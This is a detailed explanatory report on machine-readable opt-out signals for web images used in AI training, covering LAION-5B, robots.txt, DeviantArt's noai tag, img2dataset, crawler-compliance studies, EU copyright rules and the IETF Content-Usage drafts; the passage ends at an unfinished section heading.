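# Machine-readable opt-outs for images scraped from the web, and the laws that could make ignoring them unlawful

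## How web images become training data, and what an opt-out signal is

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn from billions of pictures, each paired with a short text description. Their developers usually take these pictures from the public web, where photographers, illustrators, shops and private individuals posted them for other purposes. An opt-out signal is a machine-readable statement that a picture may not be used for AI training or similar purposes. It can be a line in a file on the website, a field inside the image file or an entry in a database. It is meant for scrapers (also called crawlers), which are programs that automatically visit web pages and copy what they find. The signal itself does not stop a scraper from copying the picture. Whether the scraper's operator may lawfully ignore it depends mostly on copyright law and on the country where the copying happens.

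Suppose a photographer in Lyon publishes a photo of a footbridge on her own website, with a short French caption. She puts one opt-out on the site and another in the photo's metadata, the descriptive text stored in the image file. A client later posts a copy on a social platform that deletes metadata on upload. That copy has neither opt-out, while the one on her site still has both.

### From web page to model

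The best-documented way for web images to become training data is through LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion image links with captions. LAION, a German non-profit research group, released the list in 2022, and *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) explains how the group's volunteers built it.

LAION started with data from Common Crawl, a US non-profit that has crawled the web since 2008. Common Crawl publishes a new snapshot about once a month, and each covered around 3 billion pages at the time of the paper. A snapshot holds the pages' code. The code of the Lyon photographer's page includes an image tag, which contains the address from which a browser fetches the picture and the alt-text, a description that screen readers speak aloud for blind visitors. LAION's software went through the snapshots and extracted the image tags that had alt-text.

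Alt-text is often a string of search keywords with little relation to the picture, so LAION had to download the pictures, using about 300 small cloud machines, to check each pair. The software dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data and ran the rest through CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture and a text into two vectors, lists of numbers of equal length. It scored the match between vectors a and b by the cosine of the angle between them, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which approaches 1 when they point the same way and is near 0 when they are unrelated. English pairs needed a score of 0.28 to stay in, and pairs in other languages needed 0.26. The test removed about 90% of some 50 billion images. French captions make up 7.4% of the 2.26 billion pairs in identified languages other than English, or roughly 167 million, so a French caption would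 not have kept the footbridge out.

LAION published the resulting list without the pictures. Each entry gives the image address, the caption, the picture's dimensions, the CLIP score and automatic estimates of whether the picture is pornographic and whether it has a watermark. LAION discarded the pictures after scoring them, according to *Questions, answered*, a page on its website. Anyone who wants to train on the list must therefore download the pictures again from the listed addresses. LAION wrote a tool for this, img2dataset, that can download the whole set in a week on ten machines. The developers of Stable Diffusion trained their model on subsets of the list.

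LAION withdrew the list in December 2023, after David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found links in it to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION (2024) later released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs. Other groups have used the same method. In 2023, a separate research team published DataComp CommonPool, which contains 12.8 billion pairs from Common Crawl snapshots of 2014 to 2022. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reported 2.2 million downloads of it and its smaller versions. It is unclear how many commercial models were trained on such datasets, because companies often do not disclose their training data. Some developers collect images more directly, with their own crawlers.

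The LAION route involves at least three copying operations before training begins, and the party responsible for one may have no contact with the party responsible for the next.

| Act | Who does it | What they copy | Check for opt-outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Common Crawl | The page's code, with the image address and caption | robots.txt, a file of rules for crawlers, on the page's host |
| Caption check | LAION | The image, which LAION deletes after scoring | LAION relied on Common Crawl's check |
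| Training download | The model's developer | The image, which the developer keeps for training | Up to the developer; CommonPool's download tool looks for tags on single images and skips robots.txt |

In the dataset's documentation, Schuhmann and colleagues reasoned that site owners had consented to crawling because the crawl followed each site's robots.txt. That reasoning holds for the first row of the table but is harder to extend to the others. Common Crawl checked the robots.txt of the host that served the page, on the day of the crawl. LAION then fetched the image file, and the developer fetched it again, possibly years later and from a different host.

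The list also omits information the developer would need. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025), an audit of CommonPool, points out that such datasets record the address of each image but not of the page on which it appeared. If the two are on different hosts, a developer who wants to respect the page owner's wishes cannot tell from the list whose wishes to look up. The paper recommends that future datasets include the page address, which would be an easy fix.

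### Where a signal can sit

In September 2024 the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the internet's long-term design, held a workshop on opt-outs with engineers, publishers, AI companies and officials. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) records three ways to attach a preference to content. An owner can tie the preference to a location on the web, embed it in the content, or enter it in a registry.

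A location-based signal applies to a web address or a whole site. The robots.txt file is the usual example, and tags in a page's code or in the response a server sends with a picture work similarly. A site's owner can cover thousands of pictures with a few lines, but the signal doesn't follow a picture that is copied elsewhere. The footbridge picture on the social platform is covered by the platform's robots.txt, which the platform's administrators control. Workshop participants noted that such administrators may give the people who post there limited or no say.

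An asset-based signal is stored in the image file's metadata, so it stays with the file when the file is copied to another site or a hard disk. Images on the same page can also carry different signals. But many websites strip metadata from uploads, as in the Lyon example, both to make files smaller and to protect privacy, since a photo's metadata can reveal where and when it was taken.

An opt-out registry is a database of works whose owners do not want them used. Registries typically identify a picture by its content fingerprint, a short code that a program computes from the image itself and that stays the same, or nearly so, when somebody renames, resizes or converts the file. Of the three arrangements, only a registry could identify the platform's copy of the footbridge picture, and only if the photographer has registered the picture and the developer checks that registry. Participants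 thought registries workable in fairly closed trades such as commercial music but doubted they would work for the whole web.

None of the three is sufficient alone, and the workshop concluded that a usable system would have to combine them. In practice, location-based signals are far more widely adopted. In *Best Practices on AI opt-out*, a presentation for the International Press Telecommunications Council, which sets metadata standards for the news trade, Quinn (2025) rated robots.txt as in wide use and the embedded signals for images as not yet widely implemented. Quinn judged firewalls the most effective measure because they work even on crawlers that disregard robots.txt. Unlike an opt-out signal, though, a firewall is a barrier that needs no cooperation from the scraper. In April 2025, Hong and colleagues tried to download a random sample of 12.8 million CommonPool pairs. About 21%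 of the links failed, and 19% of those failures, or about 4% of all links, were due to a lack of permission.

### How robots.txt works

Martijn Koster, a software engineer, devised robots.txt in 1994 to keep crawlers out of parts of a site where they caused trouble. It became a formal internet standard, RFC 9309, in 2022, when Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, wrote down its grammar and the handling of errors. The file is plain text at the top level of a site. The photographer's might read:

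```
User-agent: CCBot
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /photos/
Allow: /photos/press/
```

The first two lines name the crawlers to which the rules apply, Common Crawl's and OpenAI's. The third bars them from every address on the site that begins with /photos/, including that of the footbridge photo. The fourth allows them into a folder of press pictures. The third and fourth lines both match addresses in that folder, but under the standard the longer match takes priority, so the crawlers may fetch those pictures.

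A crawler that finds no group with its own name must follow the group for "*", which covers all other crawlers. This file has no such group, so every crawler except the two it names may fetch anything on the site. If the server reports that robots.txt does not exist, a crawler may also access any resource there. If a server fault keeps the crawler from reading the file, it must treat the whole site as closed, at least for a time. The rules control only fetching, so they cannot allow a crawler to copy a picture for a search index but not for training. Newer proposals try to make that distinction possible.

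A robots.txt file covers only the host on which it sits. According to Google's guidance on the standard, the protocol and port number must match too. If the photographer's pages are on one host and her pictures are on another, even another subdomain of the same site, the four lines above do not cover her picture of the footbridge, and she needs a second file on the image host. This arrangement is common because many sites deliver pictures through a content delivery network, a company with servers in many places that keeps copies close to visitors. Lee and colleagues looked at the fifty domains that supplied the most images to an English-language sample of CommonPool. About 27% of the images from those domains came from content delivery networks, and another 19% came from website hosting services. A site owner may be unable to edit the robots.txt file on such a host.

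Many site owners do not write their own robots.txt file. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million working sites on lists of Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains in October 2026. The share with any opt-out from AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. These totals are probably a little low, since the lists came from Common Crawl, which cannot record sites that block its crawler. A random sample from the Slovak domain registry gave a share of 4.30%. Default settings of website platforms and hosting companies produced between 15% and 78% of the opt-outs on the listed sites, depending on the country. On platforms that switch the opt-out on by default, 60% to 95% of sites carry it, compared with at most 2.1% where owners must switch it on themselves. An opt-out in a robots.txt file is therefore weak evidence of what the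 site's owner wants, and the absence of one is even weaker evidence.

Owners who block crawlers by name often miss CCBot, the one that matters most for images because LAION-5B and CommonPool took their links from its crawl. Among the sites in Lawenda's survey that opted out by naming AI crawlers, the share that also blocked CCBot ranged from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland.

Robots.txt rules that name a crawler also fail to cover a person who downloads the training dataset with ordinary tools, because those tools don't use the crawler's name. Only the more lenient rules for all crawlers apply. The audit by Lee and colleagues covered 578,498 images on hosts whose robots.txt mentioned GPTBot, and 93% of them were on hosts that closed the entire site to it. Among images on hosts with rules for all crawlers, only 3.9% were on hosts that closed the entire site to everyone. These figures somewhat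 overstate how freely the images can be downloaded, because another 82.5% of the images in the second group were on hosts that closed some paths, and the audit didn't test whether each image lay on a closed path.

Some owners objected only after the crawl. Lee and colleagues found 353,324 images on hosts whose robots.txt mentioned CCBot, and 89% were on hosts that now block it completely, although the links had come from CCBot's own crawl. They attribute this to owners changing their minds after Common Crawl had archived the pages. That fits the dates, since many sites began to restrict AI crawlers only in 2023 and CommonPool's snapshots end in 2022. There may be another cause. The audit checked the robots.txt files of image hosts, but Common Crawl had visited the pages that linked to the images, so a block on the image host would not have kept the link out of the crawl even if it had been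 there all along. Either way, the dataset still sends downloaders to hosts that block the original crawler. The robots.txt standard advises crawlers not to rely on a stored copy of the file for more than 24 hours, but the dataset's list of links has no expiry date.

### What makes a signal binding

The robots.txt standard states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization" and advises anyone who needs real access control to use something else, such as a password. Any legal force a signal has must come from outside the file. The two audits of CommonPool, which share several authors, seem to contradict each other on whether robots.txt has legal force. Hong and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that it is not legally enforceable. Five months later, Lee and colleagues wrote that it is enforceable in Germany, with exceptions for scientific research. The difference comes from the country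 and how its copyright law is structured.

Copyright gives photographers control over the copying of their photos, even without registration or a copyright notice. A scraper that stores the footbridge photo on a server has made a copy, so its operator needs the photographer's permission unless a legal exception allows the copying. Several jurisdictions have exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text, images or other data to find patterns. An opt-out signal matters most where such an exception depends on whether the copyright holder has opted out.

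The European Union has a rule of this kind. Copying a work normally needs permission, but the EU's general exception for text and data mining lets companies as well as researchers copy without it, unless the owner has reserved the right "by machine-readable means". EU lawyers call such an opt-out a rights reservation. If the photographer's reservation is valid, a company that copies her footbridge photo from her site for training cannot rely on the exception and needs her permission. A German case, *Kneschke v LAION*, deals with what counts as machine-readable.

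Opt-out signals matter less under other legal arrangements. Where no exception covers the use, the copier needs permission whether or not the owner has opted out. An opt-out can still help the owner in court. Lee and colleagues, writing about US law, noted that a visible copyright notice makes it harder for a defendant to plead ignorance, and a machine-readable statement might do the same. Other exceptions apply even when the owner opts out. The EU also has one of these, for research organisations, and LAION relies on it. When people find their copyrighted pictures in its links and ask for removal, LAION replies that it may use any copyrighted material as data for its research. On that reading, an opt-out in a photographer's robots.txt would bind a company in Hamburg but not a research institute there.

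People disagree more about the default than about the design of the signals. An opt-in rule requires the owner's agreement before anyone may use a work, while an opt-out rule lets anyone use it until the owner objects. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues at Sony AI, 2026) argues that an opt-out rule amounts to "opt-in by default". Owners cannot find every copy of their work online or keep up with every new AI system, and an objection has no effect once a model has trained on the work. Participants at the Internet Architecture Board's workshop also worried that work people published before they had heard of AI models carries no objection and so remains open to use.

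The main argument for opt-out is scale. Schuhmann and colleagues wanted to open a field that a few large companies had dominated with private datasets, and a group of volunteers could not have asked permission for 5.85 billion pictures. A strict opt-in rule would probably favour firms that already own or can license large collections. That is a real drawback, but opt-out still leaves the problem of the stripped copy. An opt-in rule would give the footbridge photo the same protection on the social platform as on the photographer's site, whereas under an opt-out rule the photographer may have to argue that an objection on one site covers a copy on another, and better robots.txt files would not help with that.

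### Territoriality

Copyright law is territorial, so each country's law governs only acts done there. Through international treaties, chiefly the Berne Convention, the photographer holds a separate copyright in nearly every country, each with its own exceptions. The place of copying therefore decides which rules apply, wherever she lives or hosts her website. If Common Crawl copies her page in the United States, LAION checks the picture in Germany and a developer downloads it in Japan, three countries' laws apply to one photo, and a reservation that binds a company under German law need not bind the developer in Japan. Hutiri and colleagues note that online sharing makes such national rules hard to enforce, and according to a draft internet standard that Quinn quotes, the consequences of ignoring a preference could vary by jurisdiction. A developer can also choose the place to some extent,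 by renting servers in a country with a generous exception. To sue over the training download, the photographer has to find out where it happened, which the published list of links doesn't show.

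## DeviantArt's noai tag and whether scrapers obey voluntary signals

In November 2022, DeviantArt, an online gallery with more than 60 million registered members, introduced noai, the first opt-out signal designed for images and AI training. The signal is a request that scrapers leave a picture out of AI datasets. Site owners had already been using robots.txt for 28 years.

### A label in answer to a protest

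DeviantArt introduced noai in the same week as DreamUp, its own image generator, which runs on Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion's training data included work by many DeviantArt members, and nobody had asked their permission. According to Artnet News' *DeviantArt’s New A.I. Generator Angers Artists for Promising—But Failing—to Protect Creator’s Rights*, members who wanted to keep their work out of AI datasets at first had to opt out one picture at a time, and many had uploaded thousands. The company reversed this policy in less than 12 hours. Dazed's *I feel betrayed* reproduces the company's 12 November post, which announced that every work on the site now carried a label refusing permission for use in AI datasets. Artists who want their work included have to opt in.

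Many artists told Dazed that the change was meaningless, and one called the system "basically just a tag" that would serve as proof of their refusal. They had a point, since a label can only influence people who build datasets later, and Stable Diffusion had already been trained on the pictures. DeviantArt's new terms of service also require anyone who trains a model on pictures from the site to leave out those with the label. That may give the company a contract claim, but a scraper's operator can argue that it never agreed to the terms.

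### A tag in the page and a line in the header

The label has two forms, and DeviantArt's *UPDATE All Deviations Are Opted Out of AI Datasets* invites other sites to copy both. One is a line in the code of the page that shows the picture:

```
<meta name="robots" content="noai, noimageai">
```

The other is a line in the HTTP header, the block of information that a server sends ahead of a file:

```
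X-Robots-Tag: noai
```

The noai tag applies to any content, and noimageai only to images. DeviantArt puts noimageai in its pages and sends noai with the image files. It borrowed the format from older tags such as noindex, which site owners use to ask search engines to leave a page out of their results.

For image datasets, the header is much more useful than the tag in the page's code. Lists like LAION's omit the page's address, so download software requests the image file directly and never loads the page containing the tag. The header arrives with the image and reflects the owner's wishes on the day of the download.

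If the photographer in Lyon sets the header on her server, anyone who downloads the footbridge photo from her site next week will receive the header too. It doesn't affect copies that developers already hold or the copy on the social platform. *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping*, by Spawning, a company that builds opt-out tools, explains that an owner has to register permissions separately for every place that hosts a work.

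### How img2dataset came to respect the header

The header only works if the download software checks for it. Romain Beaumont, who helped create LAION-5B, published img2dataset in August 2021, more than a year before noai existed. LAION recommends this tool for downloading the images in its lists. At first, the tool did not check for AI opt-outs. An outside contributor added a check for noai and noimageai in version 1.34.0, according to the project's change log on GitHub, but users had to switch it on.

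Another user then submitted code to run the check by default, which drew 19 comments. The check became the default in version 1.39.0. The change log entry also mentions a new warning about "slowing down democratization of skills and art", so Beaumont seems to have accepted the new default without much enthusiasm.

The complaints that reached the press came later and asked for more. Terence Eden runs OpenBenches, a site with 250 gigabytes of photos of memorial benches. In April 2023 Vice's *An AI Scraping Tool Is Overwhelming Websites With Traffic* reported that img2dataset had sent the site so many requests that Eden's hosting company warned of a sustained attack, and that Eden had paid for extra capacity. Eden asked Beaumont to reverse the default, so that the tool would download only from sites that sent a "YesAI" header. Beaumont refused because he thought it unethical to let a small minority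 keep the large majority from sharing their images and benefiting from AI, and he accused Eden of deciding for millions of people without asking them. Beaumont's own default also decides for people without asking them, since most site owners have probably never heard of img2dataset. Eden pointed out that thousands of new tools appear every day, more than any site owner can keep up with.

The noai header would have done little for Eden's server anyway, because the tool has to request a picture before it can read the header. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / rom1504/img2dataset issues and pull requests*, a listing of the project's discussions, still showed open proposals to check headers before downloading the rest of the file, to read robots.txt, and to support TDMRep, a protocol for EU rights reservations.

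PyPI's *img2dataset* page, which carries the documentation for version 1.47.0, describes the default that remains in place. The tool skips any picture whose header contains noai, noimageai, noindex or noimageindex. A user can switch the check off by adding one option to the command:

```
--disallowed_header_directives '[]'
```

The *img2dataset* documentation invites users to read about the effects of AI before they decide whether to turn off the opt-out check. Nothing happens to a user who turns it off, and the site owner isn't notified. Downloads look much the same to the server with or without the check, since the tool requests the image either way. Users can also stay on a version older than 1.39.0 or edit the code, which its licence allows. According to Ecosyste.ms' *img2dataset* page, GitHub had 353 copies of the project by April 2025.

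Even so, the default probably matters a good deal, because most people leave default settings alone. It protects the photographer from developers who don't care either way, and perhaps from those who would rather avoid trouble, but not from a developer who has decided to take everything.

### Spawning's ai.txt

Spawning proposed a file for the same purpose. Its *ai.txt* describes a text file that sits at the top level of a site, like robots.txt, and permits or restricts the use of the site's media for AI training. Software is meant to read ai.txt when it downloads a picture, not when it crawls a page, so an owner can change the answer after Common Crawl has visited. Spawning, which also runs the Do Not Train registry, passes the permissions on to its partners, including the AI platform Hugging Face. It also offers developers datadiligence, a free package that checks Spawning's own records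 and DeviantArt's headers. A proposal to build datadiligence into img2dataset was still open in Ecosyste.ms' listing, so a developer has to add that check separately. By 2026 few sites had adopted ai.txt. IPTC's */ai.txt*, a count by the press standards body, found it at 4 of 502 news publishers. Hoffmann, Goergens and colleagues, in *From robots.txt to ai.txt*, measured about 4 million domains and found that robots.txt still dominated, while files written for AI were only emerging, especially on technology sites. A draft submitted in June 2026 to the IETF, the internet standards body, uses the name ai.txt for a different file, which would cover licence terms and audits as well as training.

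### How many sites send a signal

The noai tag has fared no better than ai.txt outside DeviantArt. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, checked the 10,000 most popular websites of October 2024 and found noai on 17 and noimageai on 16. In 2026, IPTC's *noai / noimageai meta robots* recorded the tags at one of 502 news publishers, Livedoor News in Japan. IPTC recommends the tags to publishers but describes them as informal and not standardised. These counts understate the tags' reach among pictures, because DeviantArt counts as a single site and labels all its members' work by default. But they show that few other sites took up the company's invitation.

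Site owners who want to refuse AI training mostly use robots.txt. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* covers the same group of about 500 news publishers and finds that 49% ban at least one of 63 crawlers and similar tools. They ban CCBot most often (41.3%), followed by GPTBot (38.1%). News publishers opt out far more often than the site owners in Lawenda's survey of Central European domains, where only a few percent did. IPTC counts only bans on a whole site, so it would miss a file like the Lyon photographer's, which blocks one folder.

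An opt-out signal can easily miss the scraper it is meant for. In the IPTC survey, about one publisher in eight (12.6%) names img2dataset in its robots.txt. The tool's documentation describes no check of robots.txt, and it adds an identifying name to its requests only if the user supplies one. Those publishers would have done better to set the noai header, which the tool does look for.

Some owners also remove their signals. Liu and colleagues followed 40,455 consistently popular sites through Common Crawl's records from October 2022 to October 2024. By the end, 12–14% of the most popular sites and 8–10% of the rest banned at least one AI crawler from the whole site. In the last 14 months, however, 484 sites dropped their restrictions on GPTBot. Many belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI, so large owners can use an opt-out as an opening position in a negotiation.

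Individual artists have much less control. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share work online, about two thirds of them professionals and just over half in North America. Of these, 119 (59%) had never heard of robots.txt. That share may well be higher among artists in general, because the researchers recruited through social and professional networks and 83% of respondents had already taken some step against AI. Most of those 83% used Glaze, which alters pictures to hinder AI imitation and which two of the researchers had helped develop.

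Of the 38 respondents who knew about robots.txt and had their own website, 27 had not used it, most often because they didn't know how, and nine reported having no control over the file.

The reason becomes clearer from the second part of the study, which examined 1,182 artists' websites listed by two US associations. Most ran on a handful of hosting services. The researchers opened accounts with the most common ones to see what customers could change:

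| Hosting service | What an artist could do about robots.txt | Artists' sites that banned any AI crawler |
|---|---|---|
| Squarespace | Press a button that bans ten AI crawlers | 17% |
| ArtStation | Nothing | 0% |
| Wix, paid version | Edit the file | 0% |
| Wix, free version | Nothing | 0% |
| Adobe Portfolio, Weebly | Ban search engines only | 0% |
| Shopify | Nothing | 0% |
| Carbonmade | Nothing; the service bans GPTBot and CCBot for everyone | 100% |

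The researchers found the Wix editor confusing, and nobody in the sample had used it. Squarespace's button is simple, yet only 49 of 293 customers had pressed it, although 75% of survey respondents who were new to robots.txt said they would probably adopt it. The gap isn't surprising, because people who have just read an explanation of a tool tend to be keener on it than people who have never noticed it in a menu. Squarespace also overstates what the button does, telling customers that their site "won't be scanned to train AI models" when the button only adds lines to robots.txt.

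### Which crawlers obey

Liu and colleagues also tested crawlers directly. They built two small websites with text, pictures and links. One site's robots.txt banned all crawlers with a single general rule, and the other's banned each AI crawler by name. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted between September 2024 and March 2025, and seven obeyed robots.txt. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, fetched the file but downloaded the pages anyway. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when somebody asks ChatGPT about them, visited once without reading the file, though it obeyed when the researchers triggered it themselves.

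The researchers then asked apps in ChatGPT's store to open the two sites, which brought in crawlers from 23 outside companies and developers. Only one of the 23 read the file and obeyed it, and 20 never requested it. These crawlers fetch pages to answer a user's question, so they may have little to do with training, but the result suggests that it is mostly big companies with a reputation to protect that obey.

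A larger experiment had more mixed results. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) collected 3.9 million requests to 36 websites at Duke, their university, over 40 days, and identified 130 bots by the names they gave. On one busy site, they replaced robots.txt every two weeks with a stricter version. They began with the ordinary file, then asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, then to stay out of everything except one folder, and finally to stay out of the whole site. The last two versions exempted eight crawlers, mostly from search engines.

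For each bot they calculated a compliance score between 0 and 1. Under the total ban, the only file a bot could properly request was robots.txt itself, so the score was

score = requests for robots.txt / all requests

A bot that read the file and left scored 1, and a bot that read it once and then took nine pages scored 0.1. For the 30-second rule, the score was the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. Average scores across bot types were 0.62 for the 30-second rule, 0.31 for the single-folder rule and 0.26 for the total ban. Kim and colleagues concluded that bots are less likely to comply with stricter rules.

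That conclusion needs some care because the delay was an easy test. Many bots already waited that long before the file included the delay, and a bot that made a single request counted as compliant. More importantly for AI training, the pattern does not hold for crawlers that collect training data. Their average compliance was 0.56 for the delay, 0.35 for the single folder and 0.77 for the total ban. A site owner who wants to keep these crawlers out may do better with a total ban than a detailed one.

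The two studies agree on most of the crawlers that both of them observed:

| Crawler | Operator | Obeyed a total ban in Liu and colleagues' test | Score under the total ban in Kim and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 1.00 |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 1.00 |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 1.00 |
| CCBot | Common Crawl | Yes | Not listed |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 0.04 |
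| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | Did not visit | 0.20 |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 0.03 |

Applebot's low score is an exception, probably because the Duke file admitted Google's crawler by name and did not mention Apple's. Apple's public guidance has said that in such a case Applebot follows the rules for Google's crawler, which allowed it to enter. Liu and colleagues' files made no exception for Google. If this explanation is right, the low score reflects a disagreement over how to read the file, which a site owner could settle by naming Applebot.

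The CCBot row is the most useful one in the table for the Lyon photographer. CCBot's crawls supplied LAION-5B's links, and it stayed out when the file disallowed it. A ban on CCBot would probably keep her pages out of later crawls, but a dataset could still pick up the footbridge photo through any other page that links to it.

Kim and colleagues also found that 15 of 47 bots never requested robots.txt during the total ban, so its wording could not have influenced them unless they had a stored copy. Fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file again within a week, although the standard sets a limit of 24 hours. A new ban may therefore take a while to have an effect.

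Both experiments took place between late 2024 and spring 2025, and neither tested noai or ai.txt. The 2026 surveys by IPTC and Lawenda are more recent, but they count the signals that sites send and do not test how crawlers respond.

### What a server log leaves out

Both experiments relied on server logs, which record the time of each request, its network address and the name the visitor gives, which can be false. Kim and colleagues could attribute only 317,532 of 761,956 visits to known bots. The rest came from an unknown mix of human readers and software that did not identify itself. A scraper that uses GPTBot's name can also make OpenAI appear to ignore opt-outs. Kim and colleagues attributed some of the violations logged under the names of otherwise compliant bots to such impostors. Liu and colleagues checked network addresses to guard against impostors, but not every company publishes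 its crawlers' addresses.

GLAM-E Lab's *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline*, a survey of institutions with online cultural collections, found that some bots identify themselves clearly while others hide their source, and that robots.txt does not currently prevent bots from overwhelming a collection. The EFF, a US digital rights group, warns that scrapers use misleading names and spread their requests over many network addresses. Named crawlers can therefore have high compliance scores even if unnamed ones scrape a lot. In the Duke experiment, the worst scores were for headless browsers, which are ordinary web browsers that a program runs without a window. They scored 0.01 under the total ban.

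Even a complete and accurate log would cover only the owner's server. The photographer's log cannot show who downloaded the footbridge photo from the social platform, or whether a company whose crawler stayed away got the photo from a dataset that someone else compiled.

A server log can't show whether a company obeys a signal that only restricts how it uses pages. Google collects pages for its search engine with a crawler called Googlebot. An owner who wants to stay in the search results but out of AI training can ban Google-Extended in robots.txt. No crawler uses that name. Owners use it to tell Google how it may use pages that Googlebot has already collected, and Apple offers Applebot-Extended for the same purpose. Googlebot visits as before, so the log looks the same whether or not Google uses the pages for training. In IPTC's 2026 survey, 29.9% of the news publishers banned Google-Extended,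 and they have to rely on Google's word that the ban works.

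## A shared robots.txt signal against AI training

Site owners who want to refuse AI training through robots.txt have to name GPTBot, CCBot, Google-Extended and many others one by one, and the list goes out of date whenever a new company starts to crawl. In early 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the robots.txt standard, set up the AI Preferences working group to design a single opt-out that every company's software could read. The group has produced two drafts but has not finished either. On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted a simpler competing proposal, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said they would honour it.

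### Three labels

One of the group's drafts covers the wording of a preference, and the other covers how to attach it to a page or picture. The wording comes from Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, who define a label for each of three uses:

| Label | Use | Example with the footbridge photo |
|---|---|---|
| train-ai | Changing the learned parameters of a generative AI model | A company trains an image generator on it |
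| ai-use | Feeding a work to a generative model when the user did not supply it | A chatbot fetches it to answer a question about bridges in Lyon |
| search | Selecting works and sending people to where they are | A search engine shows a small version that links to the photographer's site |

The owner gives a label the value y to allow the use or n to refuse it. The line `train-ai=n, search=y` refuses training and allows search. Any use the owner does not mention, such as ai-use in this line, has the status "unknown", and Keller and Thomson let each company decide how to treat it. Under an opt-out law such as the EU's, a company will normally treat an unmentioned use as allowed.

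The search label takes priority over the other two, so a company that may use a picture for search may also train AI models on it, provided those models serve only a search application that links back to the source. A photographer who writes `train-ai=n, search=y` therefore still permits this kind of training.

She also has to type carefully. The capital letters in `Train-AI=n` make the whole line unreadable, including any other preference on it. With `train-ai=no`, the value is neither y nor n, so the preference becomes unknown. Nothing in the format would alert her to either mistake.

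The vocabulary grew out of a proposal by Open Future, a European think tank. Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) reported on a two-day meeting in July 2025 meant to bring both drafts close to a final call for consensus. The September 2026 version still carries a note that its contents do not reflect the group's consensus. According to Cooper's *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026), the group has nearly settled the definition of AI training and has provisionally agreed on most of the one for search. Members are still arguing about the uses covered by ai-use. One open question is whether someone who pastes a link into a chatbot has supplied the work directly.

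### Content-Usage, path by path

Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, provide two ways to attach these labels. Illyes works at Google and Thomson at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. A server can send a Content-Usage line in the HTTP header, so that the preference arrives with the picture, as DeviantArt's noai does. An owner can also add a Content-Usage rule to robots.txt, with or without a path. Their example looks like this, apart from the order of the lines, which has no effect:

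```
User-Agent: ExampleBot
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=y

User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Disallow: /never/
Content-Usage: /ai-ok/ train-ai=y
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

The Allow and Disallow lines settle whether a crawler may fetch an address, and the Content-Usage lines settle what its operator may do with the content afterwards. Three addresses show the result:

| Address | ExampleBot | Every other crawler |
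|---|---|---|
| /test | May fetch; owner allows training | May fetch; owner refuses training |
| /never/test | May fetch; owner allows training | May not fetch; no preference |
| /ai-ok/test | May fetch; owner allows training | May fetch; owner allows training |

For ordinary crawlers, /test matches only the general lines, so they may fetch it, but the owner refuses training. The address /never/test matches both `Allow: /` and `Disallow: /never/`. The longer match applies, so these crawlers must not fetch it. Both Content-Usage lines match /ai-ok/test, and the longer one, which includes the path, applies. ExampleBot has its own group, so it ignores the general one. It may even fetch pages under /never/, because its group has no rule against that.

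Two rules may also have the same path and contradict each other:

```
Allow: /photos/
Disallow: /photos/
Content-Usage: /photos/ train-ai=y
Content-Usage: /photos/ train-ai=n
```

When Allow and Disallow rules conflict, the robots.txt standard applies the looser one, so a crawler may fetch the pictures. The stricter of two conflicting Content-Usage rules applies, though, so nobody should train on them. The stricter preference also applies when a header and a robots.txt rule disagree. The photographer could thus allow training on a folder in robots.txt and withhold one picture through its header, but she could not opt the folder out and use a header to allow training on one picture. However, if a single line contains both values, as in `train-ai=n, train-ai=y`, software keeps only the last, so she has allowed training.

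A crawler's habit of ignoring the general group could easily catch her out. Her robots.txt already has a group for CCBot and GPTBot, which keeps them out of /photos/ except for the press pictures. Suppose she adds a general group below it:

```
User-agent: *
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

CCBot and GPTBot are the only crawlers that miss her refusal, because they read only the group that names them, and that group has no Content-Usage rule. They may still fetch the press pictures, and she has given them no preference about training on them. To reach these crawlers, she has to repeat the Content-Usage line in their group. She has also given them no preference for the rest of /photos/, because under the draft a ban on fetching implies nothing about use.

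A crawler applies the robots.txt in force when it fetches a picture, so later changes do not affect pictures it has already fetched. If it took the footbridge photo on Monday and she added her refusal on Tuesday, the refusal covers the photo only after the crawler has read the new file and fetched the photo again. This is less of a problem with lists of links like LAION-5B, because a refusal she adds today can still reach a developer who downloads the pictures next year. The developer's software has to look for the refusal, though, and img2dataset's default check does not cover Content-Usage.

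The rule has hardly been used so far. Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage* (2026), a page by a company that audits websites, records no use outside the authors' own demonstrations as of 22 August. Internet drafts expire after six months, and the attachment draft had lapsed for some months before Illyes and Thomson published a new version on 19 August.

### What counts as training on a picture

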